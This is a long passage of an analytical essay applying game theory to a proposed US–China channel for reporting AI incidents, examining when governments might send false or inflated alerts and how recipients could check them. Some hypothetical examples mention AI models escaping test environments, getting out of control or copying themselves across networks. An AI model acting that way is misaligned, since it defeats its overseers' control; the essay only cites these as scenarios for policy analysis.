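Each level is therefore 4b wider than the one below it. When b is 0.05, the difference is 0.2. Three levels have widths w, w + 0.2 and w + 0.4, which must add up to 1, so w is 0.133. The lines are then at 0.133 and 0.467, and the recipient's three responses are 0.067, 0.3 and 0.733. A fourth level would not fit, because the extra widths alone would add up to 1.2. In general, N levels fit only if

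2N(N − 1)b < 1.

Two levels are possible only if b is below 0.25. If b is 0.25 or higher, the recipient learns nothing, as in the game where the reporter always wanted a pause.

| Bias b | Most levels possible | Width of the lowest level | Width of the gravest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.02 | 0.26 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13 | 0.53 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The reporter tells the truth about the level because exaggerating would bring a bigger response than it wants. With a hazard of 0.40 and a bias of 0.05, it wants a response of 0.45. "Moderate" brings a response of 0.3, which is 0.15 too weak, and "grave" brings 0.733, which is 0.283 too strong, so it reports "moderate". Without any message, the recipient would respond at 0.5 to everything, and its average loss would be 0.083. With three levels, that loss falls to 0.016, and the reporter's average loss falls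 by the same amount.

This argument applies only if the reporter could find its rival's response too strong. Washington might not want China to shut down networks that American companies also use, or to mistake an accident for an attack and prepare to retaliate. It is harder to think of a pause in Chinese model training that Washington would find too long. The reporter's bias may therefore be small when it warns of stolen models or a software flaw, but could easily exceed 0.25 when it asks for a pause in development.

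Even when the bias is small, the recipient may learn nothing. If it ignores every message, the reporter has no reason to make its messages informative, and the recipient is right to ignore uninformative messages. This outcome is always possible in the model, so Crawford and Sobel showed only that unproven messages can inform the recipient.

Two later changes to the model, reviewed in *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007), give some reason to expect the better outcome. Kartik added a penalty for misreporting and found that, as the penalty shrinks towards zero, only the most informative outcomes remain. Chen added a few senders who are always honest and a few recipients who believe everything, and this also led to the most informative outcome. A government that employs some officials who will not lie may therefore send better alerts even if most of its officials would. But small changes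 of either kind add little to the number of levels that the bias allows.

### Why the gravest level is the vaguest

In the example with three levels, "grave" covers more than half of the scale. Hazards of 0.50 and 0.95 lead to the same message and the same response of 0.733, which is too strong for the first and too weak for the second. The top level is the widest because each level must be wider than the one below it to deter a reporter from exaggerating. Even with a bias of 0.01, the top level covers about a quarter of the scale.

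If the two governments used a familiar scale with five equal steps, some reporters would overstate the hazard. Suppose the bias is 0.05 and a reporter's hazard is 0.38, which belongs in the step from 0.2 to 0.4, where the response would be 0.3. The reporter wants a response of 0.43, which is closer to the 0.5 that the next step would bring, so it reports the next step. Reporters in the top quarter of every step but the last would do the same. The recipient would notice and adjust, and the five labels would end up distinguishing at most three levels of hazard.

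A scale that relies on the reporter's word should therefore have narrow grades for minor incidents and a single wide grade at the top. Splitting the top into "severe", "critical" and "catastrophic" would tempt the reporter to choose "catastrophic". Blume and colleagues also describe a version by Morgan and Stocken in which the recipient is unsure whether the reporter is biased. An unbiased reporter can then convey low severities exactly, which is another reason for narrow grades at the bottom.

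To separate the worst cases, the scale needs facts that are hard to exaggerate. A short policy outline, *Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System*, would have governments report an incident if an AI system kills or seriously harms more than one person, causes losses above $200,000, or seriously disrupts critical infrastructure for more than an hour. Hospitals, insurers and network operators could confirm some of these facts. But the triggers only separate trivial incidents from the rest, since a loss just over $200,000 and a loss of $200 billion would both qualify. They also count only harm already done, so they would miss a dangerous fault found in testing before it harmed anyone.

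Melanie Sisson told VOA that word of an incident affecting nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure should quickly reach both leaders. A top alert level defined by the systems affected is harder to inflate than one defined by an adjective such as "severe". The recipient of a top-level alert would still need its own evidence to tell a hazard of 0.5 from one of 0.95.

### What a reputation for honesty is worth

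Crawford and Sobel's reporter sends one message and never deals with the recipient again, but Washington and Beijing will keep dealing with each other. In *Deterrence by Diplomacy* (2007), the political scientist Anne Sartori argues that states protect their reputation for honesty because it makes their diplomacy work. A state sometimes gives way on a lesser issue that it might have won by bluffing, and in return others are more likely to believe it when it says that an issue matters. Trager's *Multi-Dimensional Diplomacy* (2011) lists this among several ways in which exchanges without any direct cost can change beliefs, even between adversaries talking in private.

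With AI alerts, a reporter would give way by passing up a chance to alarm its rival. It could tell the rival that an incident does not affect the rival's systems, or withdraw an alert after engineers find a mistake. Each time, it gives up a possible pause by the rival and adds to the evidence that its serious alerts are sincere.

Suppose that a lie gains the reporter 10, and that the recipient's trust is worth 2 to the reporter in each later year, because its true alerts then get a useful response. Suppose also that the reporter values anything it gets next year at 90% of the same thing now (a discount factor of 0.9). Next year's trust is then worth 1.8, the following year's 1.62, and so on for ever, which adds up to 2 × 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = 18. If the recipient catches a lie and never believes the reporter again, the reporter loses all 18. If the recipient catches lies with probability q, a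 lie costs 18q on average and gains 10, so honesty pays only if

q > 10/18, or about 56%.

Deterring a smaller lie that gains 5 would take a detection rate of only 28%. The 56% needed for the larger lie is hard to reach when the facts are inside a laboratory. If the other side resists a threat, everyone sees whether the threatener fights. But if the recipient obeys an alert and nothing bad happens, it can't tell whether the pause prevented a disaster or there was never any danger. It would have to learn of the lie some other way, such as from its own tests, a victim's records or an employee who talks.

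Honest mistakes further weaken the incentive to be honest. Suppose that each year there is a 5% chance that the recipient mistakes a false alarm for a lie and stops trusting an honest reporter. Honesty is then worth less, and the detection rate needed to deter lying rises from 56% to about 86%. A recipient that wants true alerts should therefore try to tell mistakes from lies before it withdraws its trust.

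Scholars disagree about how much reputation matters between states. Mercer, in *Reputation and international politics*, studied crises before the First World War and concluded that a nation's reputation is not worth fighting for. He explains this by a psychological tendency to attribute a rival's unwelcome acts to its character and its welcome acts to circumstances. If that also applies to honesty, Beijing would blame an American lie on American character but attribute a truthful alert to the situation, so trust would be slower to build than to lose.

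Later research is more favourable to the idea that reputation matters. The statistical study *Revisiting Reputation* (2015) found that a state's past actions were closely connected to whether it faced new disputes, and that this effect extended to disputes in different circumstances. *Redefining the Debate Over Reputation and Credibility in International Security*, a review of recent books, describes a step towards consensus that reputation is important, along with a clearer idea of when. But this research mostly concerns whether a state will fight, and a government known for its resolve can also be known for lying.

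### A quiet line and a race that ends

The figure of 18 assumes that the recipient's trust is useful every year. If the channel is needed in only one year out of five, trust is worth an average of 0.4 a year and the total value of future trust falls to 3.6. A lie that gains 10 then pays even if the recipient is certain to catch it. With these numbers, deterring the lie requires the detection rate multiplied by the share of years in which the channel is used to exceed 56%, which is impossible if the channel is used only every second year. Under Kyle Chan's threshold for an alert, the channel might be used that rarely, but under Paul Triolo's lower threshold it probably would be used more often.

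A channel for rare disasters can be valuable because each use matters so much. If trust were worth 20 on the one occasion in five years, it would average 4 a year, the future would be worth 36, and a detection rate of 28% would be enough. The reporter's incentive to be honest depends on the total value it expects from the recipient's trust. Routine messages add to that value only if the reporter benefits when the recipient believes them, so a monthly test call would keep the equipment working but do little for honesty.

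An expected end to the race is a bigger problem. Suppose both governments see some chance each year that one side wins decisively, after which the loser's trust is worth nothing. A 7.4% chance each year reduces the value of the future from 18 to 10, and the reporter then has no reason not to tell the lie, even if the recipient would certainly catch it. At 30% a year, the value falls to about 3.4.

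A known end date is worse. In the last year the reporter has no future trust to protect, so it lies, and the recipient expects this and ignores its alerts. Because its alerts will be ignored in the last year anyway, the reporter has no reason to be honest the year before, and so on back to the present. Trump's belief that whoever wins AI wins is close to this case. A successful lie may also be worth more than 10 late in a close race, because a short pause could decide the winner.

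However, the two countries will still trade, face each other over Taiwan and hold nuclear weapons after any AI race. The findings in *Revisiting Reputation* suggest that a lie about an AI incident might also damage Washington's credibility on those subjects. If so, its future relations with Beijing would still give it some reason not to lie. That would not deter a leader who expects superintelligence to settle all of these questions at once.

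### Alerts that admit a failure

An alert is more believable when the sender has to admit something it would rather hide. Washington could simply ask Beijing to pause because Chinese models may be unsafe. It would be more believable if it reported that an American company had lost control of its own model and warned that Chinese models may have the same fault.

In the game with a fixed gain of 5, embarrassment gave the recipient no information if it was equally bad for the reporter with and without a hazard. But a real recipient doesn't know how much its rival would gain from a pause. Suppose it thinks that any gain from 0 to 10 is equally likely when there is no hazard, and that a real hazard adds 10 to the gain because the reporter is in danger too. As before, the recipient puts the chance of a hazard at 20% based on its own evidence, and a pause is justified above 33%. The table shows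 which reporters would find it worth sending an alert if the recipient then paused.

| Cost of the admission to the reporter | Reporters with no hazard that would send it | Reporters with a real hazard that would send it | Chance that the alert is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 20% |
| 2 | 80% | 100% | 24% |
| 6 | 40% | 100% | 38% |
| 15 | 0% | 50% | 100% |

An alert without any admission does not change what the recipient believes. When the reporter loses 6 by making the admission, more than half of the would-be liars drop out, all the honest reporters remain, and the recipient can justify a pause. At a loss of 15, every alert is true, but half of the real hazards go unreported. In this example, the reporter has to lose at least 5 before a pause makes sense.

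The admission is also hard to fake because it contains details the recipient can look into, such as the name of a company, a date and a set of attacked servers. *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk* (Kartik, 2003) models a sender who uses both cheap talk and a second kind of message that is costly to falsify. An alert likewise combines an opinion about severity, which is cheap talk, with an account of events that the reporter would have trouble making up.

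An admission lends credibility only to the claims that embarrass the reporter. Saying "our model broke out of its test environment" embarrasses the reporter, but it loses nothing by adding "yours could do the same", and the request to pause depends on that second claim. The recipient should become more confident about the incident and its cause while leaving its estimate of the shared hazard almost unchanged. It should also ask whom the admission hurts, because a government loses very little by blaming a company it already dislikes.

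### What the proposals would do about misuse

Several think tanks have proposed ways to run a US–China channel that would mostly carry unproven messages. Researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) published provisional recommendations after the May summit. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by Elmgren and Koh, proposes a voluntary line, limited to technical facts, that civilian agencies would run and use for regular exchanges between emergencies. Elmgren and Koh suggest the State Department and CAISI as the American hosts, and the foreign ministry and the Cyberspace Administration of China as the Chinese ones. They chose civilian hosts because military links are more exposed to political quarrels, and existing hotlines have gone unanswered in past crises.

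Elmgren and Koh want the line to cover shared risks such as malfunctions, loss of control and theft by third parties, with disputes over blame handled elsewhere. This excludes the subjects on which the two governments' interests diverge most, so the bias should be smaller and alerts could convey more levels of severity. The line would also carry no commitments. If the recipient owes no response, a sender can expect to gain less from lying. When the gain from lying falls from 10 to 2, the detection rate needed for honesty falls from 56% to 11%.

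Elmgren and Koh worry about political misuse: Beijing might demand concessions for joining the channel, or stop responding on it to show displeasure. They answer that neither side will bargain over a channel that both think they need. They see signs that both feel this need in China's 2025 emergency plan, which puts AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, and in Washington's concern after Anthropic limited the release of its Mythos model. They do not discuss false or inflated alerts.

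The rule against attribution could even help a state lie about an attack of its own that went wrong. The state could report the attack as a malfunction, and the recipient could not use the line to dispute that. Elmgren and Koh also define an incident as an event that endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response, so nearly all emergency alerts would come from the top of the severity scale, where the wording is vaguest. Milder reports, which can be more exact, would have to come from the regular exchanges they propose.

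In the other IAPS proposal, Godek and Elmgren give their standing dialogue four functions: agreeing on definitions, sharing information routinely, setting up notification procedures, and reviewing incidents together afterward. Agreed definitions would make it harder to stretch a word like "critical". The review would do more against deception, because officials could find out months later whether an alert was a mistake, an exaggeration or a lie. In the reputation example, this would raise the chance of catching a lie and lower the chance of punishing an honest error. But none of the four functions tests whether an alert is true when the recipient has to decide how to respond. A reporter could also mislead the review, unless the recipient had some right to inspect.

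The system with the $200,000 trigger would give this task to a joint working group of developers from both countries. They would have the skill to spot an implausible account of how a model failed, but as competitors they would also have a motive to find fault and to learn each other's methods. Reports would be voluntary and confidential, carry no penalties, and reach the group within 48 hours.

Confidentiality encourages honest reporters but makes an admission less informative. If a promise of secrecy reduced what the reporter loses by admitting an incident from 6 to 2 in the example above, the chance that an alert was true would drop from 38% to 24%, and the recipient would no longer pause. Yet Triolo told VOA that whether the channel lasts will depend on how well it protects sensitive information. The governments could keep the technical details secret and still ensure that the reporter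 loses something, for instance by publishing that an incident had occurred.

On the day the September summit ended, the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American non-profit, published *Before the first AI crisis*, in which Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking. Game theory gives this some support. Blume and colleagues describe a model by Krishna and Morgan in which the two sides first hold a meeting and the reporter then sends another message. The meeting works partly like a lottery that neither side can rig, and the reporter reveals more afterwards only if the meeting succeeds. Because the reporter dislikes this uncertainty, it is willing to reveal more in the meeting itself, and the recipient usually learns more than any single message could convey. Real diplomatic talks don't include such a lottery, but the model shows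 that a conversation can convey more than a single alert, even if nobody can check what is said.

Regular talks could protect against deception. Officials who have read dozens of routine incident reports from the other side know what a typical one contains and how long its engineers take to find a cause. An invented alert would have to match that record. But a patient government could send honest reports for years, then use the trust it had earned to tell one large lie at the point in the race when a pause by its rival would help it most.

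## The case for acting only on what can be checked

The third view is that an alert should change the recipient's estimate of a hazard only as far as the attached evidence justifies. The recipient gives full weight to evidence its own engineers can test, and none to the reporter's word or past record. It still reads every alert to learn where to look. If a government never relies on trust, its rival gains nothing by spending years earning that trust for one large lie.

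Acting only on what can be checked protects the recipient even from a reporter that always wants a pause, because the reporter can't make the recipient's models fail a test they would otherwise pass.

### When all the evidence comes out

Two economists showed in 1981 that evidence can be informative even when the person holding it chooses what to show. One of them, Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a seller of boxes of apples. Buyers can see that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples, and know the seller has counted them. The seller can be as vague as he likes but can't lie, because he guarantees what he says and anyone can count the apples afterwards. If he says "at least six", buyers conclude that there are exactly six, since a seller with more would have said so and charged more. If he says nothing, they conclude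 that the box is empty, so his best choice is to state the true number.

In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) describes a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and can show or hide each one but can't alter it. The buyer assumes that anything hidden is unfavourable, which Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", so the salesman shows everything. Economists call this result unravelling.

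A reporter that wants the strongest possible response would hide evidence that a hazard is mild. Take the 0-to-1 severity scale from the cheap-talk example, and assume that the reporter can prove the severity without any burden to itself and that the recipient knows this. If the recipient responds to unproven alerts at the average severity of 0.5, every reporter with a hazard above 0.5 will prove it to get a stronger response. Unproven alerts then come only from hazards below 0.5, which average 0.25, so the recipient lowers its response to 0.25. Reporters with hazards between 0.25 and 0.5 then prove theirs, the average falls to 0.125, and so on, until the recipient can treat an unproven alert as reporting a hazard of severity 0.

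Under these conditions, a recipient that refused to act without proof would make no mistakes. But Guttman, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2012) note in *Not Only What But also When* that this result depends on the sender losing nothing by showing its evidence and the audience knowing that the sender has it. Neither condition holds between Washington and Beijing.

### A reporter that has no proof yet

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold facts whose release would not hurt their firm's earnings. One reason is that investors can't tell whether a silent manager is hiding something or knows nothing. Jiang (2025) works through Dye's model in *Module 4*, lecture slides from Duke University. With a few changes, the model also applies to alerts.

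Let n be the chance that the reporter has no evidence yet, and let s be the severity that the recipient infers from an unproven alert. A reporter with evidence shows it only if the severity is above s. Unproven alerts therefore come from two groups. A share n of all reporters have no evidence, and their hazards average 0.5. A share (1 − n)s have evidence of a hazard below s and hide it, and their hazards average s/2. The recipient's estimate must equal the average over both groups, which gives

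s = √n / (1 + √n).

| Chance that the reporter has no evidence yet | Severity to infer from an unproven alert | Share of unproven alerts that hide weak evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | – |
| 4% | 0.17 | 80% |
| 25% | 0.33 | 50% |
| 64% | 0.44 | 20% |
| 81% | 0.47 | 10% |

With no information, the recipient would estimate 0.5. If there is a 64% chance that the reporter's engineers are still looking for the cause, a missing proof lowers that estimate only to 0.44. Even a 4% chance prevents full disclosure. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) traces the same failure in several later models to the same cause, that a sender can't prove it has no evidence.

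The first days after an incident probably resemble the bottom rows of the table, especially as neither government can count on its companies to report quickly. A month later, the reporter has had time to collect logs, so the recipient should move up the table and lower its estimate if there is still no proof. The recipient could judge this more confidently if it knew when evidence ought to exist. Dye found in *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* that firms disclose more when investors are more likely to know whether the firm has received information. Similarly, a public rule that companies must give their government the logs within, say, ten days would lead governments to share more evidence with their alerts.

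Late proof is not suspicious in itself. In the model by Guttman and colleagues, a manager may learn up to two results over two periods. If he reveals only one, investors value the firm more highly when he does so in the second period than when he reveals the same result in the first. If he revealed nothing in the first period, investors can rule out that he already had another, middling result, because he would have revealed it then.

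The timing of a disclosure sometimes exposes a reporter that held evidence back. *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (1988) describes managers who release reassuring information only after investors have learned bad news from someone else, which suggests that the managers already had it. The equivalent for an alert would be a reporter that produces an alarming log only after the recipient's own engineers have found the hazard to be mild.

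### Proof that gives too much away

Sharing evidence about an AI failure can be risky. A competitor can learn from it how the model works, and can learn from server logs which defences the intruder got past. Anyone who receives a working demonstration of an unrepaired flaw can exploit it.

Jiang also sets out Verrecchia's 1983 model, in which a firm pays a fixed cost to disclose. Suppose that giving up the evidence is as bad for the reporter as losing 0.2 of the recipient's response, measured on the severity scale. The reporter will prove a hazard only if its severity minus 0.2 is higher than the response it would get without proof, which is the average severity of all unproven hazards. If t is the lowest severity worth proving, then t − 0.2 = t/2, so t is 0.4. Hazards below 0.4 go unproven, and the recipient should infer a severity of 0.2 when there is no proof. If the loss is equivalent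 to 0.5, t reaches 1 and nobody proves anything, so the recipient learns nothing from the missing proof and keeps its starting estimate of 0.5.

The cost of proof probably varies by hazard. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) lets the cost of disclosure vary and finds that full disclosure is possible only if disclosing is worth its cost in every case. Proof may well cost most for the gravest AI hazards, because they involve the most advanced models. Suppose an unproven alert gets a response of 0.4 and a proven one gets a response equal to its hazard. A reporter with a hazard of 0.9 gains 0.5 from proof, so it will withhold the proof if that costs 0.6. A reporter with a hazard of 0.7 gains 0.3, so it will provide proof if that costs 0.1, and the more serious alert will be the one without evidence.

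A lack of proof is therefore a weak reason to disbelieve an alert, particularly early on and when the alert concerns a secret model. The third view is stronger when evidence does arrive and the recipient can test it. Grossman and Milgrom assume that nobody can forge evidence. That assumption is fair for an input that the recipient tries on its own model but poor for a text file of logs.

### How many alerts to check

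A recipient can also deter lies by checking some alerts, without checking all of them. Suppose a successful lie gains the reporter 10 and exposure costs it 40. If the recipient checks a fifth of all alerts before acting and a check always detects a lie, a liar gains 10 four times out of five and loses 40 once. That comes to 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 40 = 0, so any higher rate of checking makes lying a losing bet. In general, lying does not pay if

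share of alerts checked × share of lies a check detects > 10 / (10 + 40).

If a check detects only half of all lies, the recipient must check 40% of alerts. It must check a larger share if it acts before checking, because the liar then keeps the gain of 10 even if caught.

| Lies that a check detects | Alerts to check, if the recipient checks before acting | Alerts to check, if it checks after acting |
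|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 25% |
| 50% | 40% | 50% |
| 25% | 80% | 100% |
| 15% | Cannot deter | Cannot deter |

The recipient can thus check fewer alerts if its test catches more lies. But a test that catches fewer than one lie in five deters nobody in this example, even if the recipient applies it to every alert.

A penalty of 40 is a generous assumption. In the earlier reputation example, the recipient's future trust was worth 18 to the reporter. If losing that trust were the only penalty, the recipient would have to check 36% of alerts even with perfect tests. But a check can raise the penalty, because it may produce evidence that the recipient can show to other governments. A larger gain from lying would require more checks. If a pause late in the race were worth 40 to the reporter, the recipient would have to check half of all alerts, even with a penalty of 40.

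Checks can also mistake an honest alert for a lie. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) describes models of imperfect inspection that include both this error and the failure to detect a real violation. Suppose the recipient checks 40% of alerts, and 5% of checks on honest alerts wrongly find a lie. An honest reporter then has a 2% chance of losing 40, an average loss of 0.8. If sending a true alert is worth less than that to the reporter, the reporter will stay silent. *Inspector Leadership*, a chapter on verification, notes that avoiding false alarms is in both sides' interest.

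### Paying for checks that find nothing

If checking works, lying stops, and the recipient then has no reason to keep checking. Suppose a check lowers the recipient's payoff by 1 but always detects a lie, which prevents a needless pause that would lower the payoff by 10. When there are no lies to find, each check loses 1 with no benefit. But if the recipient stops checking, the reporter can safely lie again.

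If the recipient makes no promise about checking, the two sides settle where neither gains by changing its behavior. The recipient checks 20% of alerts, so the reporter does equally well by lying or being honest. The reporter lies often enough that 10% of alerts are false. The recipient then loses 1 per alert on average whether it checks, which always loses 1, or doesn't, which carries a 10% chance of losing 10. If it could commit to checking slightly more than 20% of alerts, the reporter would stop lying and the recipient would lose only about 0.2 per alert.

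Game theorists have studied this problem since the Cold War, when their main motive was monitoring arms agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union. They use the term "inspector leadership" for the ability to announce a checking strategy and stick to it. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) describes the inspector as a leader that commits itself publicly, and *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) shows that this commitment raises the inspector's payoff. In the 2014 model, the inspector has a limited number of visits, which the other side can count. If the inspector commits to a strategy, the other side behaves legally as long as visits remain. A recipient entitled to three checks a year would therefore be exposed after the third.

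A government could commit itself to checking alerts by publishing its checking rate, giving a permanent team its own budget, and drawing lots in front of the reporting government's officials to choose which alerts to check. Each year the team found nothing, the government would be more tempted to cut it. If alerts are rare and grave, the recipient would want to check every one, since a 10% chance of a lie is enough to justify checking, but the people who knew how to do it may have left years ago.

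### Cheap talk and costly signals in AI governance

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) is the paper on AI rivalry that deals most directly with credibility, though it is about promises rather than alerts. Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They fear that a government that doubted such a promise might start a war to prevent the United States from gaining a decisive lead. Patell works at the research institute GovAI and Guest at IAPS, which also published the proposals for an incident line.

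Patell and Guest call private diplomatic assurances "a canonical example of 'cheap talk'". Adversaries know that officials choose their words strategically, so this evidence is noisy, "but it is not valueless", and years of consistent statements may shift a rival's beliefs somewhat. Governments can also use talks to negotiate stronger measures. But Patell and Guest think diplomacy would not be enough by itself, and they turn to costly signals.

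Some costly signals don't work well for this purpose. The sender bears a sunk cost whatever it does later. An aggressive state has even more to gain than a restrained one from avoiding a war while it builds up its lead, so it would bear the same cost to appear restrained. A public promise binds the sender because breaking it would damage the sender's reputation, but Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary. They see more potential in costs that the sender recovers by keeping its word. For example, the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely, knowing that the host could seize them if the United States broke its commitment.

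A similar deposit could support an alert. Grossman also considered products whose quality buyers can't verify, and found that a seller can instead guarantee against a breakdown that buyers can see. A government reporting an incident could place money with a third country and forfeit it if a later joint review found that the incident never happened. Lying would then risk the deposit, which an honest government would expect to get back. As with the chips, though, the deposit might have to be very large to matter to a government that expects AI to decide the balance of power.

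Restraint is harder to verify than most of an alert. To trust American restraint, Beijing would need to know that no American AI system, including any secret one, could or would help to threaten it. Patell and Guest, drawing on work by Baker and colleagues and by Harack and colleagues, write that the tools for checking such claims are at an early stage and that tracking enough computing power to rule out secret data centres could be invasive. Most of an alert is a claim that something happened, which one good piece of evidence can support. But any denials it includes, such as "nobody ordered this attack" or "we have stopped using the model too", are hard to verify for the same reason that restraint is.

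Patell and Guest also point out that reassurance can be incomplete, as long as it keeps an adversary's fear below the level at which the adversary would start a war. Likewise, the recipient of an alert needs only enough evidence to pass the action threshold.

### What a strict rule would cost

Checks take time, and some hazards spread quickly. At a 40% chance of a loss of 30, a pause that costs 10 gains 2 on average, as in the earlier table. If the recipient instead waits for a perfect check, it pauses only if the hazard is real, but part of the loss, D, occurs in the meantime. Waiting then gains 0.4 × (30 − D − 10) on average, which is better than pausing immediately as long as D is below 15, half the total loss. For a patch that costs 1, acting immediately gains 11 and waiting gains 0.4 × (30 − D − 1), so waiting is better only if D is below 1.5.

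A recipient is therefore often right to wait for proof before starting a long pause, but rarely before applying a patch. Waiting would be a mistake if an agent were copying itself across networks within hours, but a fault in an unreleased model leaves plenty of time to check. The recipient could also pause only while it checks the alert, which would be less disruptive than a full pause.

A hurried check is also easier to manipulate. Milgrom found that when a buyer can absorb only some of the data, the salesman shows the most favourable pieces. A team with one night to examine three logs out of ten should expect its rival to send the three most alarming, and should assume that the other seven are no more alarming than the mildest of those three.

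A demand for proof can also be a way to spy. A recipient that doubted every alert until it saw the model's instructions, logs and training history would learn a great deal about its rival's best systems, even if its doubts were sincere. The reporter can't easily tell whether they are, so it has reason to distrust them. If proving a hazard means giving away more, the reporter will prove fewer hazards, and a strict recipient will then ignore more true alerts. Jiang reaches a related conclusion, that more competition between firms leads to less disclosure. The recipient can reduce the reporter's suspicion by asking only for what it needs to test its own systems.

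Finally, a recipient that refuses to act without proof will skip easy precautions that are worth taking. Suppose it estimates a 2% chance of a hazard from its own evidence, and an unproven alert from a rival with mixed motives raises that estimate to 4%. This is above the threshold of about 3% at which patching was worthwhile in the earlier example. A recipient that ignored the alert would leave its systems unpatched, even though acting on a false alert would only have meant installing an unnecessary patch.

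A defender of the third view could accept this and require more evidence for more burdensome responses and none for the least burdensome. The rule would then no longer be "act only on what can be checked", because the reporter's word would matter again for small requests. A decision to pause would still depend on the evidence.

Which view suits a given alert depends on four questions. The first is when a sender would gain from deception. If false alerts rarely bring their senders much, recipients lose little by using unproven ones. The second is whether rivals believe each other's warnings in practice. A history of true warnings that rivals ignored would count against discounting unproven alerts, while a history of successful tricks would count in favour of it. The third is how much outsiders can confirm. Acting only on what can be checked is workable if victims and independent researchers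 can establish the main facts without the reporter's help. The fourth is how far verification can go before the reporter has to reveal secrets that it would keep even if that meant not being believed.

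## When a false or inflated alert would pay

A government's false alert can fail even if nobody catches it, because the recipient may believe it and carry on anyway. Suppose the reporter gains 10 from a pause and loses 40 if exposed, as in the example about spot checks, and the recipient acts before it checks. If the reporter is sure of getting the pause, lying is worthwhile as long as the chance of exposure is below 25%. If the recipient would pause only one time in ten, the lie gains 1 on average, and a 2.5% chance of exposure cancels that gain. The value of lying therefore depends heavily on what an alert could make a rival do.

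### Whether an alert alone could slow a rival

Stopping a frontier programme, the work of building a country's most capable models, is about the most that the sender of an alert could ask for. In the earlier example, the recipient put the chance of a shared hazard at 31.5% after weighing the incident, its cause and its own exposure. Before it stops development, it also has to believe that nothing milder would remove the danger. If it thinks that is 40% likely when the hazard is shared, the chance that a pause is needed drops to 12.6%. That chance would have to reach 33% for the recipient to pause, or 50% if the rival keeps working and gains ground.

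Both governments seem to expect the other to keep developing AI. Before the September summit, Trump wrote that superintelligence would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", and that China's position was the same, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Having said this in public, he can't easily respond to a message from Beijing by ordering a halt, and he would also have to persuade or compel several private companies. VOA reported that Chris McGuire thought the summit's limited results might already be close to the most the relationship could bear.

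A patch is far easier to get, but a dishonest reporter gains little from it. The table gives illustrative figures for how much a liar would gain from each of three requests. A real hazard would cause the recipient a loss of 30.

| Request | Cost to the recipient | Probability of a hazard needed | Gain to a liar if the recipient agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch a piece of software | 1 | 3% | 0.1 |
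| Test its own models for the fault | 3 | 10% | 0.5 |
| Pause while the rival continues | 15 | 50% | 5 |

A recipient that puts the hazard at 15% would agree to the patch and the tests but refuse the pause. The liar would gain 0.6, which is less than the expected loss of 0.72 from a 4% chance of losing trust worth 18.

A false alert could work after a real disaster. Suppose AI agents had just shut down hospitals in several countries, and the recipient already thought it 45% likely that its own models could do the same. If it would pause at 50%, a false alert would need to add only five points. The same alert a month earlier would not have led to a pause, so a recipient should be most careful about requests for a pause when it is already frightened.

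An alert might also influence people other than the leaders who receive it. Officials who already want more caution could cite it in arguments with their colleagues, and a leak could alarm voters or investors. This pressure might delay a model's release by some weeks without anyone ordering a pause. But the alert could also speed the rival up. If a government reports an agent that can break into well-defended servers on its own, it reveals that such agents exist and who has them, and the rival's leaders may decide they are further behind than they thought.

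### Invented incidents and inflated hazards

A reporter that invents an incident would want it to have no outside victims, so that the recipient has only the reporter's word. Besides a pause, the reporter might want a pretext for new export restrictions or credit for being open. The recipient can look for signs that the reporter is afraid, such as warnings to its allies or a sudden call for outside experts. It can also offer to send engineers. An honest reporter might refuse because it has secrets to protect, so a refusal proves little, but a detailed answer would give the recipient claims to check.

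A false alert could do the reporter a lot of harm at home. The company it named would have to explain to customers and shareholders a failure that never happened, and its staff would know the truth.

Exaggerating a real incident is safer for the reporter than inventing one. The victims confirm that the incident happened, and if the recipient later finds that its own models were never at risk, the reporter can call the warning an honest mistake. But the recipient has to believe that its models share the fault, and it can test for that. Suppose it initially thinks a shared fault is 50% likely, and its test detects a shared fault four times out of five, with no false positives. If the test finds nothing, its estimate falls to 17%, which is too low to justify a pause. If a second, independent test also finds nothing, the estimate falls to just under 4%, which still justifies a patch. If a reporter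 often exaggerates, the recipient will discount all its claims of a shared hazard, including the true ones.

The nearest historical case is disputed. In December 1983 five scientists, including the American astronomer Carl Sagan, published calculations suggesting that smoke from a nuclear war could block enough sunlight to chill the planet, an effect known as nuclear winter. According to Pete Earley's 2007 book *Comrade J*, the Russian intelligence defector Sergei Tretyakov claimed that the KGB, the Soviet security service, had fabricated the theory to stop the United States from deploying Pershing II missiles in Western Europe. *Higher Education and National Security*, a 2011 blog post by Legend of Pine Ridge, calls the claim unsubstantiated, while the Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's *The Kremlin's pipe dream* presents a KGB origin as established.

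Tretyakov's claim is weak evidence for that. Ridley, a newspaper columnist sympathetic to the claim, concedes that Tretyakov's KGB colleagues may have exaggerated their role, though he has no doubt that the KGB spread the fear. The dates also fit poorly, because the first Pershing II missiles reached West Germany in November 1983, a month before the paper appeared.

There is better evidence that Soviet spokesmen exploited the theory. They claimed that Soviet scientists had confirmed it independently, and many people in the West believed them at first. But the Soviet models borrowed assumptions from the American study, and the modelers took until 1985 to correct a known error in how much sunlight the smoke would absorb. Nuclear winter influenced the American debate about nuclear weapons but did not prevent the deployment.

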